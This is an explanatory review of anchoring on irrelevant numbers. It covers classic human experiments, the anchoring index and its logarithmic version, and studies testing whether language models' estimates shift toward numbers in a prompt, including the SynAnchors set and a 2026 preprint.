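# Anchoring on Irrelevant Numbers in People and Language Models, and Whether Their Stated Reasons Mention It

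## What is anchoring, and how is it measured?

Anchoring is a bias in numerical judgment. People who have just seen or heard a number, called an anchor, tend to give estimates that are too close to it. Some anchors are reasonable starting points, such as the price of a similar house nearby. Others have nothing to do with the question but still pull estimates toward them.

The best-known demonstration comes from a 1974 *Science* paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and then asked what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Participants first judged whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated it. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

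Kahneman and Tversky marked the wheel from 0 to 100 but rigged it to stop only at 10 or 65, which gave them two groups with known anchors. Students at the University of Oregon wrote the number down before answering. The number gave the students no information about the United Nations, since as far as they knew it was the result of a spin. Kahneman described the rigging decades later in his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, in a passage that the blog post *The Irrationality of Price Anchoring* (2011) reproduces.

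The book and the paper differ in two small ways. Kahneman calls 25 and 45 averages in the book, but they are medians in the paper. He also describes asking participants for their best guess, whereas the paper has them reach an estimate by moving up or down from the given number. This difference matters a little, because telling participants to move from 65 practically tells them to start there, and some of the 20-point gap may come from their following that instruction.

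### The standard procedure, and anchoring without it

Most later experiments keep the two steps and drop the instruction to move from the anchor. Chapman and Johnson (2000), in *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, describe the usual sequence, in which people first answer a comparative question about whether the answer is higher or lower than the anchor, and then give a number. They also point out that researchers use the word "anchoring" for this procedure, for its result and for whatever mental process produces that result. The three meanings need to be kept separate because two procedures can produce similar results for different reasons. When "anchoring" refers to the result, it means that the final judgment is too close to the anchor. A judgment that moves away from the anchor shows the opposite effect, which psychologists call contrast.

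The comparative question makes participants attend to the anchor and presents it as a possible answer. Outside a laboratory, people are rarely asked whether the number of doctors in town is above or below a friend's street address. Does a number influence estimates when nobody has proposed it as an answer?

In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) tested for basic anchoring, their term for anchoring on a completely uninformative number that nobody asks the judge to consider as a possible answer. In their first study, students drew a slip from a bag that supposedly held a large range of numbers, but everyone who received an anchor drew 1,930. Some students followed the standard procedure, comparing 1,930 with the number of countries in the United Nations and then estimating the number of countries. Others compared it with the number of physicians and surgeons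 in the local phone book before estimating the number of countries in the United Nations.

Wilson and colleagues saw a weakness in this design, because people who have compared 1,930 with one quantity may go on to compare it with the next. In their second study, most of the anchored participants therefore made no such comparison. Each received an identification number between 1928 and 1935 on an adhesive note and copied it onto the questionnaire. Some then checked the colour of the ink, some whether the number had four digits, and some whether it was greater than 1920 or 1940. Participants then estimated how many physicians the local Yellow Pages listed. Estimates still rose when people had given the number enough attention.

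### Irrelevant and informative anchors

An irrelevant anchor carries no information about the answer, and the clearest case is a randomly drawn number. An informative anchor is one that a sensible person could treat as evidence. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment in which Northcraft and Neale gave real estate agents a packet of information about a local house and varied the listing price. The lower the listing price, the lower the agents' estimates of the house's appraised value. Wilson and colleagues did not find this surprising, since sellers do not pick listing prices at random. The chapter *Anchoring effect* describes a judge with a mixed file who has just heard the prosecutor demand 34 months in prison. That demand may be informative because the prosecutor has read the file, though he also has an interest in the outcome.

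It is hard to say when the influence of this sort of anchor becomes an error, because the estate agent should give the listing price some weight and nobody knows exactly how much. A random number should get no weight, so any systematic movement towards it is a mistake.

Researchers can sometimes find an error even when the numbers are informative, but they need a cleverer design. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and gave a median estimate of 2,250. The other saw the same factors in ascending order and gave a median estimate of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The first few multiplications are relevant to the answer, so using them is not a mistake in itself. The difference between the two groups' estimates reveals the bias, because the order of the factors cannot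 change the product.

Another reason Chapman and Johnson prefer irrelevant anchors is that people in ordinary conversation assume a speaker mentions things for a purpose. A participant might reason that the experimenter would not have brought up 65 unless it had something to do with the answer. The estimate would then move because the participant was being cooperative. To avoid this, experimenters make it obvious that the anchor is irrelevant. One study that Chapman and Johnson cite built the anchor from participants' own phone numbers and then asked for the year of Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe. The experiments in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) used the last digit of participants' mobile numbers.

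Some people do take a random number for a hint, so it also helps to ask them directly. In two of their earlier experiments, Chapman and Johnson asked participants whether the randomly generated anchor was informative. The experiments conflicted on whether the answers of people who said yes moved more than those of people who said no, but in both, the answers of people who called the anchor uninformative still moved towards it. I think this is the best reply to the objection that people are treating the anchor as a hint.

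Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tests both kinds of anchor in one experiment on language models. Jhang labels the same number either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable reference source, so any difference between the two conditions comes from the label. The number is wrong in both cases, so a model that knows the correct answer may reasonably ignore it under either label.

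### The anchoring index

A gap of 20 percentage points means little until one knows how far apart the anchors were. In *Anchoring Revisited*, a study of the comparative question, the gap between high-anchor and low-anchor estimates was about twice as large with distant anchors as with near ones. Researchers therefore divide the movement of the estimates by the distance between the anchors. The measure goes back to Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, and *An Experimental Study on Anchoring Effect of Consumers’ Price Judgment* gives it in this form:

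anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55, or about 0.36, so the estimates moved a little over a third as far as the anchors did. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. Values outside that range are possible but unusual. For example, the index is negative when there is contrast, meaning that the estimates move in the opposite direction from the anchors.

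The wheel study, as published, gives no estimate from people who saw no number, so it cannot show whether 10 affected estimates more than 65 did. Jacowitz and Kahneman first had a calibration group estimate each quantity without an anchor. They then set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers, so the anchors were low and high by the standards of people like the participants. An unanchored group also makes it possible to compute a separate index for each anchor. *Cognitive Biases of Consumers’ Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* gives the formula: the anchored median minus the control median, divided by the anchor minus the control median. For illustration, suppose a control group had put the African share at 35%. The high anchor would then score (45 − 35) / (65 − 35) = 0.33, and the low anchor (25 − 35) / (10 − 35) = 0.40.

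The choice of anchors also affects the index. Chapman and Johnson report that anchors of up to 28 times a lottery's expected value still moved people's selling prices, but that the effect was proportionally smaller for the most extreme anchors. A low index can therefore result from extreme anchors as well as from people's resistance to anchoring.

Subtraction works well enough for percentages. It works badly for quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of physicians in a city, where a few people answer in the tens of thousands and an error of 500 may be trivial or enormous. Jhang's version of the index uses natural logarithms, which turn ratios into differences:

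log anchoring index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

In an invented example, the true value is 300, the anchors are 450 and 200, and the estimates are 320 and 290. The estimates differ by a factor of about 1.10 and the anchors by a factor of 2.25. The index is the ratio of the natural logs of these factors, 0.098 / 0.811, or about 0.12. Jhang sets every pair of anchors at the true value times 1.5 and divided by 1.5, so the denominator is the same for every question, apart from rounding.

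In this example the ordinary index is also 0.12 (30 / 250), because the numbers are close together. The two versions differ more over wider ranges. With invented anchors of 100 and 10,000 and estimates of 500 and 2,000, the ordinary index is 0.15 and the logarithmic index is 0.30. Even the wheel result drops from 0.36 to 0.31 on the logarithmic scale, so a human result measured with one version can't be compared directly with a model result measured with the other.

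### Putting the question to a language model

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing to predict the next word or fragment of a word, and usually train it further to answer questions. Given a user's text, called the prompt, the model computes a probability for each possible next fragment. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the step, so the same prompt may yield 45% on one run and 40% on the next. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train reasoning models to write a long one. The chain of thought can change the answer because the model uses it to compute the text that follows, but it may leave out other things that influenced the answer.

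An anchoring experiment needs many estimates under each anchor, so researchers recruit many participants or send a model the same question many times. Jhang ran each question as an independent call with no memory of earlier ones. The same model could therefore answer under a high anchor, a low anchor and no anchor without one answer affecting another. Human experiments compare separate groups because a person who has seen 65 can't then answer as if they hadn't.

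Repeated runs of one model can't fully replace a sample of people, because people differ in what they know, while the runs differ mainly through the random choice of text fragments. A thousand runs are more like asking one person the same question a thousand times, with their memory wiped in between, than like asking a thousand people. With enough runs, researchers can estimate precisely how one model responds to one prompt, but they need many models and many questions to support a claim about models in general.

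### Shift, report, and shift without report

Researchers can measure the shift in estimates only across groups or repeated runs, not from a single answer, because a participant who says 45% after seeing 65 might have said 45% anyway. They assign anchors at random so that the groups differ systematically only in the number they saw.

Researchers have to measure separately what the judge says about the number. Wilson and colleagues asked participants how much writing down the identification number had influenced their answer, on a 9-point scale from "decreased it a great deal" to "increased it a great deal", with "had no effect" at the midpoint. For a model, researchers can search the chain of thought for a reference to the anchor, but they have to decide whether a mention alone counts. A model that writes "the random number was 65, which seems too high" has mentioned the anchor without saying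 that it influenced the estimate.

Comparing the average shift in estimates with the share of participants who report no effect doesn't show whether those reports are accurate. Suppose that estimates rise by 10 points on average and that 80% of participants report no effect. If the remaining 20% each moved by 50 points, they would account for the whole rise, and everyone's report would be accurate. Researchers can check this by testing whether the participants who reported no effect still gave different estimates from people who saw no anchor. Wilson and colleagues ran this test and found that the anchor had also shifted the estimates of people who denied any influence.

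Selection can bias the test because people deny being influenced after they have been randomly assigned an anchor. If people infer from a high estimate that a high anchor affected them, removing those who admit influence also removes high estimates, and the shift among the deniers will look too small. The equivalent test for a model keeps only the runs whose written reasoning omits the anchor and compares the estimates under high and low anchors. Selection can bias that comparison too, in a direction that depends on which runs omit the anchor.

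## How strongly do irrelevant numbers move people's estimates?

Anchors move people's estimates a lot under the standard procedure, and the effect is easy to reproduce. Jacowitz and Kahneman asked one group whether the Mississippi River is longer or shorter than 70 miles and another group the same question with 2,000 miles, then asked both groups to estimate its length. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, give the median estimates as 300 miles after the low anchor and 1,500 after the high one. The medians differ by 1,200 miles and the anchors by 1,930, which gives an anchoring index of 0.62. The river is about 2,320 miles long, so both medians were too low, the low-anchor group's by a factor of nearly eight.

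Anchoring also held up when psychologists began retesting their field's findings. *Investigating variation in replicability* (2014) reports the Many Labs project, in which research groups repeated tests of 13 published effects on 36 samples totaling 6,344 participants. Ten of the 13 effects replicated consistently. Yoon and colleagues report that the project found a stronger anchoring effect on factual questions than the original study had. The project published its failures as well as its successes, so journals' preference for successful experiments can't explain this result.

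*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis, pools 2,601 results and finds an average effect of 0.825 in Hedges' g. This measure divides the gap between two groups' average estimates by the typical spread of estimates within a group, with a small correction for small samples. If one group saw a high anchor and the other a low one, and estimates followed a bell curve, a g of 0.825 would put the average person in the high-anchor group above about 80% of the low-anchor group. The meta-analysis finds extensive publication bias, but the effect stays large after correction. An earlier version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, reports almost the same average (0.824) and describes the reduction from correcting for publication bias as small.

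Results vary widely around the average, and about 94% of the variance reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. The effect is smaller or absent when the anchor is a random number, when it measures something other than the quantity being estimated, or when people merely see it beforehand. So 0.825 is probably too high for the effect of a random number.

Psychologists have found it hard to tell whether some people resist anchors better than others. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues) bases the conclusion in its title on more than 50,000 anchored estimates. In a preregistered experiment on about 650 people, reported in *Does ego depletion reduce judgment adjustment for both internally and externally generated anchors?* (Röseler, Schütz and colleagues, 2020), how far someone moved towards one anchor poorly predicted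 how far they moved towards another. The effect sizes here describe groups of people answering particular questions, and nobody can yet use them to identify individuals who are prone to anchoring.

### Numbers that nobody proposed as an answer

Basic anchoring is a harder case, because nobody suggests that the number might be the answer. In Wilson and colleagues' first study of 116 students, some compared 1,930 with the number of countries in the United Nations or the number of local physicians, while others drew a slip that let them skip the comparison. The anchor raised estimates of the number of countries, which was 159 at the time, but only among students who said they knew little about the question. The rest gave fairly accurate answers whether or not they had drawn a number.

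Among the students who knew little, the correlation (r) between having an anchor and giving a higher estimate was .37 after the comparison with countries and .25 after the comparison with physicians. By convention, an r of .1 is small, .3 is moderate and .5 is large. A g of 0.825 corresponds to an r of about .38 when the groups are equal in size. The anchor's effect was statistically significant across the two versions combined, but the difference between the versions was not. Wilson and colleagues concluded that a number can influence people even if they don't consider it as a possible answer.

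Sixty-three students spread over four conditions are weak support for that conclusion, because a sample that small can easily miss a real difference between the two comparisons. The students also rated their own knowledge after giving their estimates. Students who had just written down an absurdly high number may have rated their knowledge as low because of it, which would make the anchor look as if it worked mainly on people who knew little.

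The second study, with 549 students, varied how much attention people had to pay to their identification numbers before they estimated the number of physicians. The effect was r = .16 for people who only checked the colour of the ink, r = .29 for people who checked whether the number was above 1920 or 1940, and r = .48 for people who compared it with the number of physicians. In a later study by the same team, one group that made this last comparison estimated 745 physicians on average, while people with no anchor averaged 219.

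Wilson and colleagues concluded that the effect grows with attention, and a straight-line trend accounts for 84% of the variance between the conditions. But the group with the largest effect was also the only one that considered the number as a possible answer. The other four anchored groups did not differ significantly from one another. They also didn't follow the trend closely, because people who only noted the ink colour gave significantly higher estimates than people with no number, while people who counted the digits did not. I think the study is good evidence that the comparative question strengthens the effect, and weaker evidence that attention does.

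The third study is a better test of attention, because nobody compared the numbers with the quantity they would estimate. Wilson and colleagues told 110 students that they were in a handwriting study. Some copied five pages of numbers close to 4,500 (35 numbers in all), others copied four pages of words and one page with seven numbers, and others copied only words. The students then estimated how many current students at their university would get cancer in the next 40 years, in what they thought was a separate health survey. Copying five pages of numbers raised the estimates, but copying one page did not.

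The effect of the five pages was small to moderate (r = .19) and only just significant. It did not extend to the other questions in the health survey. Wilson and colleagues suggest that by then the copied number was competing in students' minds with their own answer about cancer. The researchers had also chosen the anchor to suit the cancer question, so it may have been a poor anchor for the rest.

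Students in all of these studies at least copied the number out. In 2008, Critcher and Gilovich claimed that a number can sway an estimate just by being in view, such as the number on a football player's shirt. Psychologists call this incidental anchoring, and it has not held up well. The Replication Index blog post *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021) rejects the claim, and an update to the post notes that David Shanks and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in 2020 from a meta-analysis and new experiments. *Evidence against subliminal anchoring* (2021) reports two failed preregistered attempts to reproduce the effect with subliminal anchors, which are numbers that people do not consciously see.

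These failures do not directly contradict Wilson and colleagues, because Wilson's participants had to do something with the number. Wilson and colleagues doubted that the page numbers and clock faces people glance at in a day would affect unrelated judgments. But the effect seems fragile even when people do something with the number. Brewer and Chapman titled a 2002 paper on it *The Fragile Basic Anchoring Effect*, and the third study's best evidence for it barely reached statistical significance.

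### What people will pay

In 2003, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested whether irrelevant numbers still influence people who are spending their own money on familiar goods. Each of 55 MBA students turned the last two digits of their social security number, a US government ID number, into a price in dollars. For each of six products, including wine, a cordless keyboard and Belgian chocolates, the students said whether they would buy it at that price and then stated the most they would pay.

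The purchases were real. A random draw set the price, and participants bought the product at that price if it was lower than the maximum they had said they would pay. It was best to answer honestly, because understating the maximum could mean missing a good deal, and overstating it could mean paying more than the product was worth to them.

The digits still had a strong effect. Yoon and colleagues, who review the experiment and its replications, report correlations of .32 to .52 between the digits and the maximum price students stated. Depending on the product, the 20% of students with the highest digits offered 2.16 to 3.46 times as much as the 20% with the lowest.

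Replications have had conflicting results. Bergman and colleagues found the effect for five of six products among 116 Swedish undergraduates, but Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found it for none of six among 78 American undergraduates. In the American experiment, students with the highest numbers offered slightly less than those with the lowest.

The source of an anchor might affect how strongly it moves people. Fudenberg and colleagues used random numbers from a computer, while other studies used social security numbers, which 34% and 15% of participants in two earlier experiments by Chapman and Johnson had called informative. Yoon and colleagues therefore gave some of their 116 students a price from their social security number and had the others draw one from a deck of 100 cards. The source made no detectable difference. Each extra dollar in the anchor raised the average offer by 19 cents,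 an anchoring index of 0.19.

Other differences in procedure did not explain the conflict either. Yoon and colleagues got similar results in a classroom and in a laboratory, and whether they presented the task as a marketing lesson or as an experiment. In a third experiment, students drew a new number for each product, so that no single number would stick in their minds through repetition. The effect was 26 cents per dollar. Asking students to recall what they had paid for similar things did not weaken the effect.

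The effect did depend on how the anchors compared with the prices people had in mind. In the first of these experiments, 24% of students would not pay $25 for the keyboard, and 91% would not pay $75. For the chocolates, 91% would not pay even $25. Someone who would never spend $25 on chocolates has little reason to react differently to $75. Across the studies, anchors had larger effects when they spanned more of the range of plausible prices, and they spanned the least of it, on average, for the products in the failed replication. Yoon and colleagues think this explains only part of the failure.

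Their pooled estimate is r = .27, a clear effect but smaller than in the original experiment. They also used a p-curve to check for selective reporting. If the effect is real, the p-values of significant results should cluster well below the 5% threshold, and 24 of the 26 were below 2.5%. I find this less reassuring than it looks, because the test assumes independent results and these came in batches of six from the same participants.

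*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) pooled 53 studies of what people would pay for things or accept for giving them up, and also found a moderate effect, smaller than the early studies had suggested. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that field experiments of ordinary purchases have found weak effects or none. Random prices do change what people offer, but probably by less than the famous experiment suggests.

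### Judges and doctors

Expertise does not seem to protect judges from anchoring, though knowledge may have protected the students who knew the size of the United Nations. The chapter *Anchoring effect* describes an experiment by Englich and Mussweiler on trial judges with more than 15 years of experience on average. Judges who considered a prosecutor's demand for 34 months in prison gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered a demand for 12 months in the same case, an anchoring index of about 0.36. The demand came from a computer science student playing the prosecutor, so the judges had no professional reason to trust it. The effect was about as large among law students with no experience.

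Englich, Mussweiler and Strack later used a number unrelated to the case, whereas a computer science student might have thought about the case before naming one. They had legal professionals throw loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter, and those with the higher throw chose longer sentences.

This need not conflict with the result on knowledge. A student who knows that the United Nations has about 160 members can recall the answer and ignore 1,930. A judge cannot learn from experience the correct number of months for a particular case, and so still has to choose one from a range.

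Irrelevant numbers also move doctors' estimates of the chance of a disease. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, sent Iowa family physicians a description of a 32-year-old woman with a cough, chest pain and shortness of breath. Some of the 191 who replied first said whether her chance of a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blockage in an artery of the lung, was above or below 1%. The others said whether it was above or below 90%. They all then estimated the chance, and the average was 23% after the low anchor and 53% after the high one.

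Their treatment plans were unrelated to the anchor when Brewer and colleagues scored each plan by its most aggressive step, from waiting, to tests, to drugs or hospitalization. They had seen the same pattern in 81 HIV-positive patients, who estimated the risk to a partner after a condom broke. The patients' estimates averaged 43% after the low anchor and 64% after the high one, but their recommendations to the partner did not differ significantly.

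The study may have been too crude to detect a difference in treatment, since nearly two thirds of the physicians fell into the middle category, leaving little room for movement. Still, the anchor had a standardised effect of .51 on the physicians' estimates, and the estimates had a relationship of .33 with treatment. If the anchor had changed treatment through the estimates, its effect on treatment should have been about .51 × .33, or .17. Brewer and colleagues found −.01. With about 175 physicians, chance could produce a gap that large, but not easily.

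One explanation, which the journal's editor suggested, is that the estimates do not drive the treatment. Worry about a patient may lead a doctor both to estimate a high probability and to order more tests. An anchor would then raise the estimate without changing the worry or the tests. Brewer and colleagues prefer the explanation that the anchor changes how people use the percentage scale, but they can't rule out the editor's. Either way, an anchor can shift an estimate without changing the decision, though this doesn't apply to the judges, because the number they gave was the decision.

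Brewer and colleagues did not tell the physicians that the 1% and 90% anchors were picked at random, so some of the 30-point gap may come from physicians taking the number as a relevant hint.

### When the effect is large, small or absent

The anchoring index looks fairly similar across very different questions. In every experiment below, people compared the anchor with the quantity they were about to estimate or, for prices, said whether they would buy at the anchor price. The first two rows use medians and the rest use averages.

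| Judgment | Low and high anchors | Estimates | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the Mississippi (Jacowitz and Kahneman) | 70 and 2,000 miles | 300 and 1,500 miles | 0.62 |
| African share of UN members (Tversky and Kahneman) | 10% and 65% | 25% and 45% | 0.36 |
| Prison sentence, trial judges (*Anchoring effect*) | 12 and 34 months | almost 8 months apart | about 0.36 |
| Chance of pulmonary embolism, physicians (Brewer and colleagues) | 1% and 90% | 23% and 53% | 0.34 |
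| Chance of HIV infection, patients (Brewer and colleagues) | 1% and 90% | 43% and 64% | 0.24 |
| Maximum price for a product (Yoon and colleagues) | a range of prices up to $99 | 19 to 26 cents more per dollar of anchor | 0.19 to 0.26 |

The comparative question contributes most to effects of this size. Without it, Wilson and colleagues found small to moderate effects when people did something with the number, and later researchers have struggled to find any effect when people only see it.

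Published studies usually differ in several respects at once, so comparing them is a poor way to isolate the other causes. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports a preregistered experiment on 1,968 people that tested many of these causes together. Anchors that carried less information about the answer had smaller effects. People who felt they knew more about the question moved less, which fits the United Nations result, although researchers can't assign knowledge at random. Giving people a second mental task at the same time made the effect larger. Putting the anchor and the estimate on separate pages made little or no difference, and the same was true of paying for accuracy. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* links incentives to smaller effects across the published studies, but I trust the experiment more on that point.

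More extreme anchors also had larger effects in this experiment. The anchoring index can still fall as anchors become more extreme, because estimates can move further in total while covering a smaller share of the distance. Even an impossible anchor can affect estimates. The chapter *Anchoring effect* describes an experiment in which asking about an age of 140 raised people's estimates of Mahatma Gandhi's age. But two anchors may produce the same answer if both are far above anything people would consider, as with $25 and $75 for a box of chocolates.

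The effect is also weaker when the anchor and the answer measure different things. Strack and Mussweiler found that a number had less influence on estimates of the Brandenburg Gate's width when people had first compared the number with the gate's height rather than its width, although both are lengths. Frederick and Mochon found that a number of calories in French fries did not anchor estimates of their fat content in grams. People are also more likely to use an anchor in the same format as the answer. If the answer is in dollars, for example, they are more likely to use a dollar amount than a percentage. An identification number has no unit that could differ from the answer's, which may partly explain why it could influence estimates of the number of physicians.

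## Do irrelevant numbers in a prompt move language models' estimates?

Irrelevant numbers move some language models' estimates, but the results vary even more than they do with people. In an experiment from late 2026, a small model's estimates moved almost as far as the anchors did, while a larger model's barely moved. The choice of questions matters a great deal, because a model that already has a firm answer tends to give that answer regardless of other numbers in the prompt.

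### Early tests

Some of the early evidence comes from numbers that could reasonably inform an estimate. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, found that the stronger GPT models of the time consistently followed the numbers in hints. Those hints were facts and expert opinions, as Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, so the experiment can't show how much of the models' movement toward those numbers was a mistake.

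In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including anchoring. Their anchoring test follows the standard human procedure, with a control version that leaves out the comparative question. The number in that question is closer to a wheel-of-fortune number than an expert's opinion is, but a model might reasonably take it for a hint unless the prompt says it is random.

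### SynAnchors

Huang and colleagues built SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions, to test both the standard procedure and basic anchoring. They wrote a few examples, had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generate more in the same style, and discarded the unsuitable ones by hand. They wanted questions whose answers they could verify but models were unlikely to have memorised. For example, they asked how much the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter rather than how tall it is.

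Sixty of the questions use the standard two steps. In one, the model first has to choose whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then estimate the number in the same conversation. The anchors lie between half and twice the true value. For example, the world's avocado farms use about 6.9 billion cubic metres of water a year, and the anchors for that question are 3.65 and 10.85 billion. A few questions have no factual answer, such as how much the model would pay for a cinema ticket, where $15.50 counts as the true value.

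The other 40 questions test basic anchoring. Each prompt opens with a sentence that contains an unrelated number, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114", and then asks for an estimate, such as the weight of a pelican. Another prompt gives the number of socks in a drawer as 939 and asks how many billion trees are in the Amazon rainforest (the true value is 390).

Huang and colleagues generally asked each question 100 times in each condition. For the two-step questions, they compared the estimates after high and low anchors. They counted a question as anchored if the difference was statistically significant and the anchoring index was above 0.4. For the unrelated numbers, they compared answers with and without the extra sentence, using a measure of relative change:

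R-Error = average of |estimate with the number − estimate without it| / estimate without it

Here a question counted as anchored if the difference was significant and the R-Error was above 0.2.

| Model | Average index, two-step questions | Two-step questions anchored | Unrelated-number questions anchored | All questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
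| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 47.7% | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63.0% | 34.2% | 51.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.59 | 58.6% | 36.8% | 46.3% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.39 | 38.5% | 45.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
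| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

The number before B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The two smallest models had the highest shares of anchored questions. They also often failed to give a usable answer to the two-step questions, so those results are less reliable.

Huang and colleagues credit reasoning for the low scores of the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, but the evidence is weak. GPT-4o does not write a long chain of thought before answering, yet its share was only two to five percentage points higher than theirs. It did slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 on the unrelated numbers. DeepSeek-R1 also helped write the questions, which may have raised or lowered its score.

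More seriously, both measures ignore direction. Huang and colleagues take the absolute value of the index, so a model whose estimates move away from the anchors scores the same as one whose estimates move towards them. One prompt mentions 514 phone notifications before asking how many centimetres the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter. If that sentence led a model to answer 10 instead of 15, the R-Error would be 0.33, even though the estimate had moved away from 514.

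Random variation also raises R-Error. Suppose a model answers 400 half the time and 600 the other half, whatever number the prompt contains. Pairing its answers at random gives an R-Error of about 0.21. The significance test would usually keep this question out of the anchored share, but the question would still raise the model's average R-Error.

An odd remark about socks might also change an answer because it is odd, whatever number it contains. Huang and colleagues could have ruled this out by comparing two versions of the remark with different numbers, as they did for the two-step questions. A change can also pass the 0.2 threshold without bringing the answer much closer to the anchor. Moving from 15 cm to 19 cm would pass, but that is less than 1% of the distance to 514.

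The two-step questions compare high and low anchors, but these anchors are not clearly irrelevant. The prompts do not say where the numbers come from, and because the numbers are between half and twice the true value, they carry information about it. A model whose own guess was ten times too high would become more accurate by moving towards either anchor.

For these reasons, the results are hard to compare with human ones. Huang and colleagues put the usual human index at 0.4 to 0.6 and conclude that most of the models are at least as anchored as people. Six of the 11 averages are above 0.4, but taking absolute values can only raise the averages. The three lowest averages are for the large models GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, which newer models have since replaced.

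### One number, two labels

Jhang avoids several of these problems by keeping the sign of the index and telling the model where the number came from. The preregistered study is a single-author preprint from November 2026. Jhang selected 36 two-step questions with factual answers from SynAnchors and wrote 24 more. Preliminary tests used 10 of the 60 questions, and the main experiment used the other 50.

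Anchors set at 1.5 times and two-thirds of the true value would be about 10.4 and 4.6 billion cubic metres for the avocado question. One version of the prompt attributed the number to a random-number generator and also asked whether the answer was higher or lower than the number. The other version attributed it to a reliable source.

Jhang ran the experiment on six model configurations: OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at both low and high reasoning effort. In the main round, each configuration answered each question once for every combination of condition and answer format. A single answer is a noisy measure of how a model responds, so the averages over many questions matter more than the index for any one question.

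When the models gave a single direct answer, the average index for random numbers was about 0.95 for Qwen3-8B and 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b. Jhang describes the averages for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as small. The high anchor in each pair was 2.25 times the low one, so on Jhang's logarithmic scale, an index of 0.95 means Qwen3-8B's estimates were typically about 2.15 times as large after the high anchor as after the low one. For gpt-oss-120b, they were about 3% larger.

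These averages are descriptive. Jhang ran the preregistered test of whether the index was above zero on only two configurations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b, and found no significant effect in either, though this does not show that they were immune to anchoring. Qwen3-8B had no preregistered test, but its average is so high that chance is unlikely to explain it.

Qwen3-8B's estimates followed numbers that the prompt had called random, so the model probably wasn't treating them as expert information. gpt-oss-120b may have responded so differently because it is far larger, because Qwen3-8B ran with its reasoning switched off, or because the two models had different knowledge relevant to the questions.

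According to Jhang, the work closest to this design is AnchorBench, which Borjigin and colleagues presented at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2026. This benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models, also separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones, and it varies how the number enters the prompt. A model might treat a number in a comparative question differently from the same number in a passing remark, as Wilson and colleagues' participants did.

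### When the model already has an answer

A model can have a small anchoring index simply because it knows the answer. A model that has learned the length of the Mississippi will answer about 2,320 miles whatever number the prompt mentions, so its index on that question is zero. We can't tell from that question how the number would affect the model if it had to estimate.

Jhang used the ten preliminary questions to check whether each configuration already knew the true values. GPT-6.1 Sol and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash failed the check, so Jhang dropped the preregistered anchoring tests for them and reported their results only descriptively. GPT-6.1 Sol's small index is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to an anchor on a question it could not answer from memory. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b passed, so their small indices are more informative, but ten questions are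 a small sample of what a model knows.

Six of those ten questions came from SynAnchors, whose creators chose them in 2025 to be unfamiliar to models. Newer models may know more, and they may also have trained on SynAnchors, which has been public since then and includes the true values. Jhang lists exposure to public questions among the study's limitations.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that how strongly a single model anchors can depend heavily on the questions. It tested gpt-oss-120b on general-knowledge questions and on questions about invented quantities, which no model could have memorised. The median anchoring index was 0.000 on general knowledge and between 0.90 and 1.01 on invented quantities across all six versions of the prompt, which varied the personality the model was told to adopt and whether the prompt named the effect. Each version had 150 to 160 questions,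 so a few unusual questions are unlikely to explain the difference.

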